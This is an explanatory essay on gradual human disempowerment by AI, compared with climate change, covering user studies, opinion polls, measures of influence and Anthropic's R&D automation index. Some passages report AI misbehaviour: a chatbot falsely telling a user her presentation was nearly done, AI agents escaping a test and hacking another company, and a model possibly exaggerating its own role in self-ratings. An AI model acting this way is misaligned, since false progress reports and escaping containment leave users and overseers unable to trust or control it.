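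They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. Because it's rarely possible to tell someone's values from a transcript, they mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to any of these. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest on four levels, from none to severe. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government was plotting against her, or a user might let it make decisions in all areas of her life.

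Even the most common kind of severe case, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. That would be 76,000 conversations a day for an assistant that had 100 million a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

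To find out whether people liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general, and this held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false, but those who had acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of them had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted and regretted it at once, with "It wasn't me" a typical reaction.

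This resembles the town in the example, where people are content until a disagreement shows them what they have given up. But the low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The high ratings are better evidence, because the researchers did not use satisfaction to identify the conversations.

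Even so, the high ratings don't show that people like losing control. A lonely person might approve of a conversation because it comforted her, and would have approved just as much if the assistant had asked what she wanted. Sharma and colleagues could not compare the two responses. Their classifier was also only roughly accurate. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a weak test on a scale with four levels.

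Companies also use people's preferences to train their assistants, so the ratings could affect how later assistants behave. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which predicts which responses people will like, on 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over someone's judgement. Choosing the model's highest-scoring responses did not much change how often answers were disempowering. Training on preferences therefore may not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to correct it.

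The study measures something narrower than loss of influence. A person can believe an assistant's false claims about her neighbour without losing any power as a voter, and a clear-headed person can still lose her job and her say over the economy. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without the kind they measured. Their study is relevant to the comparison with climate change because it found that people often give good ratings to conversations in which they hand over their judgement, which makes dissatisfaction an unreliable warning.

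### People who feel more capable

Interviews with regular users suggest that many feel they are gaining power. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Between April and June 2025, participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them and watched them at home and at work. The most common experience participants reported was a stronger sense of agency, meaning the ability to shape the world around them.

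Some of these gains look real. A man in Singapore whose son is autistic had not known what to ask the boy's clinicians, and a chatbot helped him judge whether they knew their job. He gained influence without handing over any decisions. His case supports the view that people can often benefit from AI without losing influence.

Other participants kept relying on AI after it had failed them badly. An American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to prepare the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had improved her life in much more important ways, including helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. If one obvious failure doesn't outweigh a general feeling of progress, a loss of influence that causes no obvious failure is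 even less likely to.

Participants felt progress mostly in their private lives. Beacock and colleagues distinguished five kinds of agency, such as completing tasks, thinking clearly and managing emotions. Participants reported fewer gains in "structural" agency, the ability to navigate and shape complex systems and institutions, which is closest to what influence means here. A German actor and support worker who used AI daily felt powerless over its effect on society and said, "I can't stop it." Many participants also worried about becoming dependent. One American caught himself reaching for a chatbot to do a simple sum. Most participants still planned no change in how they used AI.

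Relative disempowerment might feel like this combination at an early stage, with people more capable in their own lives but less able to affect where society is going. But the study found a small gain in structural agency, not a loss, and someone who feels powerless over AI may have felt just as powerless over globalisation. The study also recruited only daily users, so it left out people who had tried chatbots and disliked them. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI systems.

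Larger surveys give a less positive picture. Just Capital, an American organisation that polls the public about business, runs a monthly monitor of people's experience of AI. The polling company Harris questioned 1,010 US adults for the second edition between 30 September and 2 October 2026. The monitor's score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones, leaving out people who don't know. Just Capital's *36% of Recent Grads Would Use AI-Freed Time to Build Something* reports that Americans were positive on balance about their experience so far, and that productivity at work was a major reason. They were also positive about the future, but markedly less so.

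People who expect the future to be worse than the present are not simply reassured by today's benefits. They may also be less satisfied with the present than the monitor suggests. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 50% of Americans called AI good for them personally and 49% called it bad. The monitor allows for neutral or mixed feelings, while the poll's figures leave almost no room for them, so the two results may not conflict. But the poll makes it hard to argue that most Americans are too pleased with AI to object to it.

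### Products that people use and wish did not exist

People can also keep using something they would rather nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with TikTok and Instagram, using experiments that gave college students real incentives to reveal how much they valued the platforms. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the students benefited from the platforms. When the researchers also counted the harm a popular platform does to people who stay off it, the benefit became a loss, and active users preferred the platform not to exist.

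A person can benefit from joining an app and still be better off if it didn't exist. Suppose that a student's wellbeing is 0 if nobody uses the app. If everyone else uses it and she doesn't, she misses invitations and jokes, and her wellbeing falls to −20. If she joins, it rises to −5. Joining makes her 15 units better off, so a researcher who asked how much she would need to be paid to leave might conclude that the app was worth 15 to her. Yet she would be 5 units better off if the app disappeared.

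Climate change also involves people doing what suits them individually at everyone's expense, but someone who gives up flying suffers the same warming as someone who doesn't. In a product trap, people who don't use the product are harmed most, and they can reduce that harm to themselves by using it. Each new user increases the harm to those who still abstain.

Some uses of AI could easily work this way. If most job applicants send out hundreds of applications written by AI, an employer may start using AI to sort them, and an applicant who writes three careful letters by hand will fare badly. She will probably start using AI too, and it will help her. All the applicants might prefer the old arrangement, in which people wrote and read the letters, but their behaviour would look like enthusiasm for the new one. Social media is a closer parallel to delegation than climate change is, because the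 same act benefits the person who does it and adds to the pressure on everyone else.

AI may not be such a trap yet. Bursztyn and colleagues studied only two entertainment platforms and one type of user, and AI is often useful even to people whose friends and rivals don't use it, as when a chatbot helps someone fix a broken door. Finding out how common the trap is would require experiments that ask AI users what they would choose for everyone as well as for themselves.

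One survey provides partial evidence. *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern Among American Public* (Just Capital, 2026) found that 72% of Americans in August 2026 supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Support was 78% among both daily users and people who used AI a few times a week. Those who used it less were no more likely to oppose a pause, but more of them were unsure.

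So using AI often does not seem to stop people from wanting restraint, which is evidence against the idea that its benefits will keep them quiet. But the restraint they want may have little to do with influence. When asked in the survey what a pause should address, 21% chose data privacy and security, 20% chose safety, 16% chose accuracy, and only 10% chose society's overreliance on AI. Most daily users also said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, so a successful pause might lead them to delegate more.

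### When chosen delegation becomes a loss

Someone who hires an accountant is using her influence over her taxes to get them done by someone better at it. The same could be true of a person who asks an AI system to manage her pension, or of a city that votes to let one control its traffic lights. If people hand over decisions freely and like the results, it seems patronising to tell them they have lost something. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deferring to someone isn't necessarily harmful, and that the high ratings in their study could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

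The objection is right as long as people can take back the decisions they hand over. Someone who can dismiss her accountant tomorrow has kept her influence over her taxes. In the town example, suppose residents have a 15% chance each year of disagreeing with the system. If they can overrule it whenever they disagree, they gain 10 units every year and lose nothing. If they must live through one bad year before they can take the decisions back, they are on average about 33 units worse off by the time they do. If they can never take them back, they lose an average of 5 units a year, or 200 over 40 years. Residents are equally satisfied during the first good years in all three cases.

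Irreversible choices can be reasonable. At a 5% chance of disagreement, the town would be better off even if it could never reverse its decision. People also bind themselves on purpose, like the smoker who pays someone to hide her cigarettes. But she knows what she is giving up and wants to protect a goal of her own. A town that has had five good years doesn't know whether its risk is 5% or 15%, and if it guesses wrong, it can't reverse the decision when it finds out. The decision may also harm people who had no part in it because they weren't born yet.

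A choice can also become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. A patient who switches from her doctor to an AI system can switch back next year. But if nearly all patients switch, fewer students train as doctors, practices close, and eventually she has no doctor to go back to. The market might still supply doctors for the few who want them, as it does handmade shoes, but probably at a price most patients couldn't pay.

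The objection also applies only to people who chose to delegate decisions. When an employer lets AI select job candidates, the candidates haven't made that choice, and they may find that nobody at the company can explain or change the result. The employer saves money, while the candidates lose their chance to persuade someone. This resembles ordinary pollution more than a pleasant surrender of control, and candidates who notice it have good reason to complain.

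Satisfaction is a poor test of whether people who choose to delegate a decision have lost influence over it. A better test is whether they could take the decision back if they wanted to. Residents keep most of their influence, even if they never use it, as long as the benefits office employs enough trained caseworkers to take over from the AI system. If the office has dismissed all its caseworkers, residents may have lost that influence but be just as happy with the service.

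## Measuring influence without an equivalent of temperature

Governments have an agreed measure of climate change, the rise in global average temperature. Nobody has found an equivalent for human influence, so people may be unable to tell how much of it they have lost to AI or whether a policy is helping. A town can count the caseworkers who could take its benefits decisions back from an AI system, but it is much harder to measure lost influence across a whole economy, culture and government.

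### From temperature to a carbon budget

Researchers measure warming in degrees above an agreed baseline, the average temperature for 1850–1900. A government can therefore adopt a target such as 1.5°C and find out roughly how close the world is to it.

Temperature also has an unusually simple relationship with carbon dioxide, the main cause of warming. Each extra tonne adds about the same amount of warming, whoever emits it and whenever. The central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Researchers call the amount that can still be emitted before a given level of warming the remaining carbon budget. For another 0.1°C, the budget is 0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 220 billion tonnes, which would last between five and six years at 40 billion tonnes a year.

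*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the latest carbon budget for 1.5°C. The calculation starts from average human-caused warming in 2016–2025 and allows for pollutants other than carbon dioxide. These will add some warming even if countries cut pollution, partly because particles in dirty air cool the planet and cleaner air has fewer of them.

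| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Warming left before 1.5°C (1.50 − 1.24) | 0.26°C |
| Subtract 0.10°C for other pollutants | 0.16°C |
| Carbon dioxide that would cause 0.16°C | about 360 billion tonnes |
| Subtract emissions since the middle of the decade, and a little for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost | about 220 billion tonnes |
| Budget at the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C | 130 billion tonnes |

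The last figure is 130, not 140, because the earlier figures are rounded. If emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year, the world will use up the budget in a little over three years.

The budget could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how far countries cut other pollutants, and that range is larger than the entire remaining budget. People can still use the budget to compare choices. A coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year for 40 years would use about 0.15% of it, and a minister can weigh that against the electricity the plant would produce.

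A city council deciding whether to let an AI system choose which restaurants to inspect can't make a similar calculation. Nobody knows what fraction of the residents' influence the decision would take away, or how much they can safely lose. The losses may not even add up in a regular way. Delegating inspections might be harmless while people still run the licensing office, but serious once AI systems run that too. Kulveit and colleagues list where such tipping points lie among the open questions.

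### Stand-ins for influence

In place of a direct measure, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking proxies for influence. For the economy, alongside labour's share of income, they would track AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much of the most popular content is created mainly by people, how common and deep relationships with AI have become, and how well AI systems can move people emotionally or invent ideologies. Their political measures include the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and whether voting and other democratic tools still change what governments do.

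Almost any of these measures could change while people's influence stayed the same, or stay the same while it fell. Labour's share of income might fall because workers had bought stocks and retired early, or hold steady while companies paid people to approve whatever an AI system recommended. Laws were becoming more complex long before AI, and a chatbot that explained the tax code could give citizens more say over it. Newspapers written entirely by people can still be full of a dictator's propaganda. The fraction of decisions made by AI comes closer to measuring influence, but a caseworker who signs 1,000 claims a day without reading them could count as having decided them all.

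Pollsters could ask people how much influence they have, but satisfied people have had little reason to find out. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of AI conversations cover users' own beliefs and choices, not their influence over institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers have no external reference point for many of these systems. Researchers can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that elections are 70% as effective as they used to be.

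Choosing a baseline year is also a problem. In 1900, hardly any country let women vote in national elections, and much of the world lived under colonial rule. An index that started then would probably show large gains in influence, even if AI later reversed some of them. An index that started in 2020 would treat the influence people had that year as full influence, although a billionaire and a garment worker had very different amounts.

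A single index would also have to specify whose influence it measured. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it depends on who is in control and at what level. For example, a hospital manager who lets an AI system write the nurses' rota may gain control over staffing while the nurses lose control over their weekends.

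Chin and colleagues also warn that people can lose control because they rely on indicators that lag behind events. Labour's share of income is probably one of these, because a company could keep paying its purchasing staff for years after it started letting an AI system choose its suppliers.

Measuring whether people could take decisions back from AI may be more useful. A benefits office could record how many staff can decide a claim without AI, and how long they took to resume work by hand in a practice exercise. It could also record how often an appeal to a person changes the result, though a low rate might mean either that the system was usually right or that appeals were useless. These figures would be informative about one office, but combining them with figures from a stock exchange and a film studio would be much harder.

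### What capability scores leave out

Researchers have made more progress in measuring what AI systems can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. These measures have something like a unit, and people can use them to compare new models with old ones.

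An AI model's capability score doesn't measure how much decision-making people have handed over to it, much as an estimate of coal reserves doesn't measure how much coal people have burned. Two countries might use the same model, one to decide asylum claims and the other only to translate documents for the officials who decide them. The model's capability score would be the same in both.

Even a low score would be little reassurance. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control to AI systems that are far from superintelligent, and can lose it without any AI system gaining it. A crude program that rejects job applicants for using the wrong keywords takes the decision away from a manager as completely as a sophisticated one would. Faulty software that disrupts food deliveries reduces a town's control over its food supply without giving that control to anyone else.

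Capability tests can also run out of difficult tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure without new tasks. Unlike a thermometer, which keeps working as the planet warms, METR's test needs a continuing supply of harder tasks, and METR must check how long people take to complete them.

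Anthropic adds that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also judges existing tests insufficient. It notes that the evidence is patchy and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

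### Anthropic's measure of who leads the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026, comes closer to measuring delegation. It estimates how much of the company's own AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

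This index improves on capability scores because it measures what people have let AI do. A similar index for hospitals or government ministries would be valuable. But a rising share doesn't necessarily mean that people have given anything up. Suppose staff lead 100 projects in February and Claude leads none. By August, Claude might have taken over 26 of those projects, giving it a 26% share. Or staff might still lead all 100 while Claude leads 35 extra projects that nobody would have had time for, which also gives it a share of about 26% (35 of 135).

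Leading a task is also different from deciding what to work on. A researcher who asks Claude to find out whether a training method works has chosen the question and can ignore the answer. If she asks Claude which methods are worth testing and accepts its list, she has handed over more influence, but both tasks could be rated AL4.

Anthropic's figures on supervision may be more relevant to influence. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were doing research and engineering at any one time. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one flagged record in 2,000, reach a person. If the automated checks are reliable, 50 may be plenty. But the people see only the cases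 that software has selected, like the caseworker who receives only the claims that a system marks as contentious.

The index also relies on self-rating, since Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. A model might exaggerate its own part in a project. Replacing the rater with a newer model could also change the score even if the work had not changed. Anthropic could reduce that risk by having people and several models rate the same sample of old records every time, much as a weather station might run an old thermometer beside its replacement.

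Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from other organisations access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could catch careless or self-serving ratings, but they would still have to decide what counts as leading.

Surveying staff does not easily solve the problem. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the level of detail and framing of its questions. Its own earlier research had also shown that it is difficult to get accurate answers to such surveys.

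### Formal measures of human power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) tries to define influence mathematically. It represents people's agency at a given time as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong and effective influence. The paper describes this as an orientation, not a calibrated scale. The number doesn't specify how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest, so nobody could use it to work out whether France is at 0.6 or 0.8.

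They also define a separate quantity, the probability that people will avoid permanently losing their agency. This is useful because people's present agency can differ from their long-term prospects. A country that let AI systems run its government during a one-year emergency might have little agency that year but excellent prospects of recovering it. Another country might still hold elections that change policy, but have poor prospects of keeping that agency because it has closed every office that could operate without AI.

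Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a formula for a person's power. They do not assume that anyone knows what she wants, so they start with a wide range of goals she might have. For each goal, they take the probability that she would attain it, discounted for delay. They suggest squaring these probabilities, which gives more weight to options she can rely on. They then add the squares and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives her power in bits.

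Suppose a patient can be sure of getting any one of eight treatments she asks for. Ignoring delay, her power over her treatment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the hospital's system grants each possible request only half the time, each of the eight probabilities is 0.5. Their squares add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2, so her power is only log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The measure therefore falls when people's requests stop having reliable effects, even if the list of treatments stays the same.

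To combine many people's power into one figure, Heitzig and Potham use a second formula that gives more weight to people with less power. A parameter sets how much more. Suppose two people can each be sure of attaining any of eight goals, and an AI system then leaves one with only five and gives the other 100. The parameter affects how heavily the first person's loss counts against the second person's gain.

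| Inequality parameter | Aggregate power before | Aggregate power after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2.00 bits | −log₂(1/5 + 1/100) = 2.25 bits |
| 2 | −log₂(1/8² + 1/8²) = 5.00 bits | −log₂(1/5² + 1/100²) = 4.64 bits |

The parameter sets how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. At 1, the system has increased human power, but at 2, the system has reduced it. Someone has to choose the value, and no measurement can settle that choice.

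Heitzig and Potham designed the formula as an objective for AI systems, not as a national statistic. To calculate it for a country, a statistics office would need to model what people would do to pursue every goal they might have. The work is more immediately useful for making explicit the choices involved in designing a measure.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives tests for a measure of power. The measure should not depend on a prior guess about what people want, and it should count steering but not luck. It should also have a meaningful zero and one, and support an index of how much power people have lost. POWER, an established measure that averages the best results a person could get across many possible aims, fails the test about luck, because someone who receives a fortune whatever she does would score highly although she steers nothing. For the same reason,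 POWER could miss relative disempowerment.

A rival measure, "empowerment", is based on how strongly a person's actions determine what happens next. It avoids the problem of luck, but it doesn't account for whether those effects help the person get anything she wants. A tenant who could set her lights to a thousand colours might score high on empowerment and still be unable to challenge her eviction.

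### How weights can decide the message

Suppose a statistics office avoids these formulas and averages two proxy measures. Over ten years, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 58%, and the share of decisions that people make falls from 95% to 60%. These figures are invented, but a similar combination could occur if companies kept their staff while handing decisions to AI.

| Weight on income | Weight on decisions | Index before | Index after | Fall |
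|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 63.5 | 58.2 | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 77.5 | 59.0 | 24% |
| 10% | 90% | 91.5 | 59.8 | 35% |

A government that wanted to reassure voters could publish the first index, and a campaign against automation could publish the third, without either falsifying anything. Even equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on how the measures are scaled. If the office first set both measures to 100 in the starting year, as statisticians often do, the equally weighted index would fall by 20% instead of 24%.

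The decision measure also has implicit weights, because it counts an order for printer paper and a declaration of war as one decision each. A fall in the human share of decisions from 95% to 60% might be trivial if AI systems had taken over only the paper orders.

Global temperature is also an average, but its weights are much easier to defend because each reading counts according to how much of the planet's surface it represents. Climate researchers face a choice more like the one in the example when they add methane to carbon dioxide. They usually compare the two gases by their effects over 100 years, and a shorter period would give methane more weight. Governments have worked with that convention, so an index can be useful even if its weights are arbitrary. Fixing the formula in advance would at least prevent an office from changing it when the results were embarrassing.

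Researchers can calculate how much warming each greenhouse gas causes, which limits disagreement about how to weight the gases. Nobody can yet calculate how much influence people lose when labour's share of income falls by one percentage point. Until someone can, it would be better to publish the measures of influence separately than to combine them in an index. If the share of decisions that people make fell from 95% to 60%, that would get more attention on its own than as part of an 8% fall in an index.

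### Temperature had to be constructed too

No thermometer measures the temperature of the whole planet. In *A Vast Machine* (2010), the historian Paul Edwards describes how scientists built a global record from readings taken for other purposes, such as weather forecasting. Weather stations moved, and towns grew up around them. Ships switched from measuring the temperature of seawater in buckets to measuring it at their engine intakes, which gave slightly different results. Scientists had to estimate the effect of each change and use models to turn scattered readings into a global picture.

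Influence might be hard to measure partly because few people have tried for long. National income was once an unfamiliar idea too, and statisticians now publish it every quarter. The comparison with temperature is only partly encouraging, because researchers disagree about what would count as a single measurement of influence. Old weather records were flawed, but nearly all of them contained readings of the same quantity in units that scientists could convert.

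Temperature is unusually well measured, even within climate science. Forster and colleagues report little consistency among the main records of rainfall over land, and cite a finding that only 13.4% of the world's land meets international requirements for monitoring rainfall. Researchers studying influence may similarly have to work with several incomplete series that do not always agree.

Governments have had a clear record of rising temperatures for decades, yet the response to climate change has been inadequate. The lack of a similar measure for people's loss of influence to AI therefore can't be the whole reason to expect a weak response. But the response to warming might have been weaker still without the temperature record, because investors and governments would have found it harder to see what they stood to lose.

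### Frozen lakes and public alarm

A better measure may not be the best way to alarm people. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Dubey and colleagues compared people's reactions to equivalent climate trends shown in two ways. Some participants saw continuous data, such as a town's average winter temperature each year, while others saw yes-or-no data, such as whether its lake had frozen.

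Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no data thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.4 of a standard deviation, so the average person in the yes-or-no group gave a higher rating than roughly 66% of the other group. Follow-up experiments and a computational model suggested a reason. Temperatures vary widely from year to year, so a slow rise is easy to overlook. A lake that used to freeze most winters and now rarely does seems to have changed suddenly, even though the climate has warmed gradually.

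Campaigners could use the same method for AI without an overall measure of influence. Each year, a town could publish whether an official had read the largest planning application, or whether any parent had won an appeal over a school place. A run of yeses followed by a run of noes would be easy to understand, and might alarm residents well before an index changed much.

This method may work less well with AI. Townspeople who used to skate are likely to see an unfrozen lake as a loss, but they might celebrate the first tax office to run without staff. The experiments also measured how serious people thought the effects were, not whether they would pay for a remedy or vote for one. The researchers could choose lake data that matched the temperature trend. A campaigner who picked one dramatic change in how a town makes decisions would have no such trend to show that it was typical, and an opponent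 could pick a different example.

### Targets and treaties

Governments that want to limit a problem together usually need more than alarm, because they have to agree on what each will do and check that the others are doing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so experts developed equipment to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors could use it without much disruption. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. They argue that no comparable method exists for detecting an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance, because researchers can't yet interpret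 the internals of these systems well enough to convince one another.

The lack of an equivalent of temperature is a serious obstacle to some AI treaties but not to all. The missile treaty did not need a measure of the risk of war, and the ozone treaty restricted particular chemicals instead of setting a limit on skin cancer. Governments could similarly agree that no court will sentence anyone without a human judge. Inspectors could check whether a judge was present, but they would find it harder to tell whether she had thought about the case or just signed what the system recommended.

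Governments could make rules to preserve human influence without a general measure of it, but nobody could work out whether the rules were enough. UNEP can calculate its emissions gap only because countries have agreed temperature targets. If a government kept its human judges while letting AI systems run its police and budget, it could claim to have preserved its citizens' influence. Critics might well disagree, but they couldn't calculate a shortfall.

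Countries also have reasons to choose flattering measures, and climate policy shows how much an independent check can help. Forster and colleagues put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 at 56.3 billion tonnes, while countries' own inventories add up to 45.7 billion. Most of the difference comes from forests, because governments count much of the carbon that managed land absorbs as a reduction in their emissions. But scientists can also check inventories against air samples, and studies that estimate emissions from methane in the atmosphere have consistently found that national inventories, on average, report too little methane. By contrast, anyone who doubted a ministry's claim that its officials still made 90% of its decisions would have to ask the ministry for its records.

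## What people already know and fear about AI

The climate comparison works only if people know about the danger and still don't do enough about it. Whether that is true of AI depends on which danger they know about. Polls from 2026 show that most Americans believe that AI is dangerous, that it may escape human control, and that it will take people's jobs. The polls reveal very little about whether Americans believe that people are gradually losing influence to AI, because they included no question about it.

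### Danger, escape and unemployment

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, and Boston 25 News reports that 64% called the pace "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In February, 63% answered "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found that most people in both parties agreed, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying so.

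In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But opinion about AI isn't fully settled. In the same poll, 39% thought it was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer.

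The fear that AI could escape control is common, and it predates most of the recent news. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* reported in May 2023 that 61% of 4,415 adults saw a risk to humanity. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October 2026, in which 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. About the same share had said so in August 2025.

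The figure hardly changed, which is surprising even allowing for small differences in the questions and samples. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and Weber's work on climate suggests that a bad experience should cause a burst of alarm. One explanation is that almost nobody experienced the attack, and most people only read about it. Another is that people who were already worried became more worried, which a count of worried people would not show.

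The most common fear is about jobs. In the October survey, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74%) or illegal immigration (60%). Fewer people fear for their own household. In June, 53% of 4,531 adults feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*. This may be an increase, since *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier polls, found that most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years. But the June question covered whole households, which would produce a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

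Alarm about AI varies more between countries than concern about the climate does. In the survey of 125 countries by Andre and colleagues, 89% of people wanted their government to do more about warming. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll about AI by the research firm Public First, which covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to society, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many rich countries therefore have the widespread awareness that the climate comparison requires, but it is not safe to assume that every country does.

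### The question the polls leave out

None of these polls has a question on whether people have lost any say over the economy, culture or government to AI, or expect to lose it gradually. The AP-NORC poll comes fairly close, with about eight in ten adults saying it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

But "human control" could mean several things. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots try to kill everyone. A government could prevent that while people still lost much of their influence. Suppose a bank, a ministry and a newspaper chain each hand most of their decisions to AI systems that obey their owners perfectly. No system has escaped, and a person could switch off any of them. But borrowers, citizens and readers now have less chance of persuading anyone to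 change a decision. The eight in ten were never asked about this arrangement, and many of them might find it satisfactory.

Theusch also said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He was talking about his influence over the technology, which he may never have had.

Another near match is the annual survey of American fears by Chapman University in California. In the 2026 edition, AI "harming the political process" ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). The ranking doesn't show whether people who fear this are thinking of a faked video of a candidate, which could spoil a single election, or of a state that no longer needs to listen to voters. The top fear, corrupt officials, is arguably about influence too, since a corrupt official serves someone other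 than the public, but AI can't be the reason it ranks first, because it does so every year.

People seem to value having the final say. According to Rutgers, Americans use AI but don't want it in charge. That is evidence about what they would approve of, but someone can disapprove of a practice without knowing that it is happening to her. A woman who opposes letting AI decide loan applications may not know that an AI system rejected hers. She might also be satisfied with a supervisor who signs everything the system recommends.

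A pollster could test the fourth belief more directly by asking whether people like the respondent have more or less say over companies and government than they had five years ago, and only then asking what caused the change. Asking whether AI is reducing people's influence would be a poor test, because people who dislike AI would tend to agree with any criticism of it. Even the better questions would measure what people believe about their influence, and they may not have tested that influence recently. But their beliefs are what matter here, because people are unlikely to demand a remedy for a loss they don't think is happening.

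### Headlines about today and headlines about doomsday

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, studied how people weigh different dangers from AI in three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain (SciTechDaily, *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025). Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, while others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

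Participants were much more worried about present risks, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about future catastrophes. Headlines about catastrophe made them more afraid of it, but they remained more concerned about present risks.

Gradual loss of influence has features of both groups. It may already have begun, as biased decisions have, but its worst effects are distant and hard to picture. People's responses may therefore depend on how it is described. A headline about a father whose appeal over a school place never reached a person describes a present problem, while one about humanity losing the ability to steer its future sounds much more like a doomsday prediction. The experiments suggest that the first would cause more concern, but Hoes and Gilardi did not test headlines about influence. They also published their results in April 2025, before AI agents broke out of a test and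 attacked a company, so some of what seemed distant then may seem present now.

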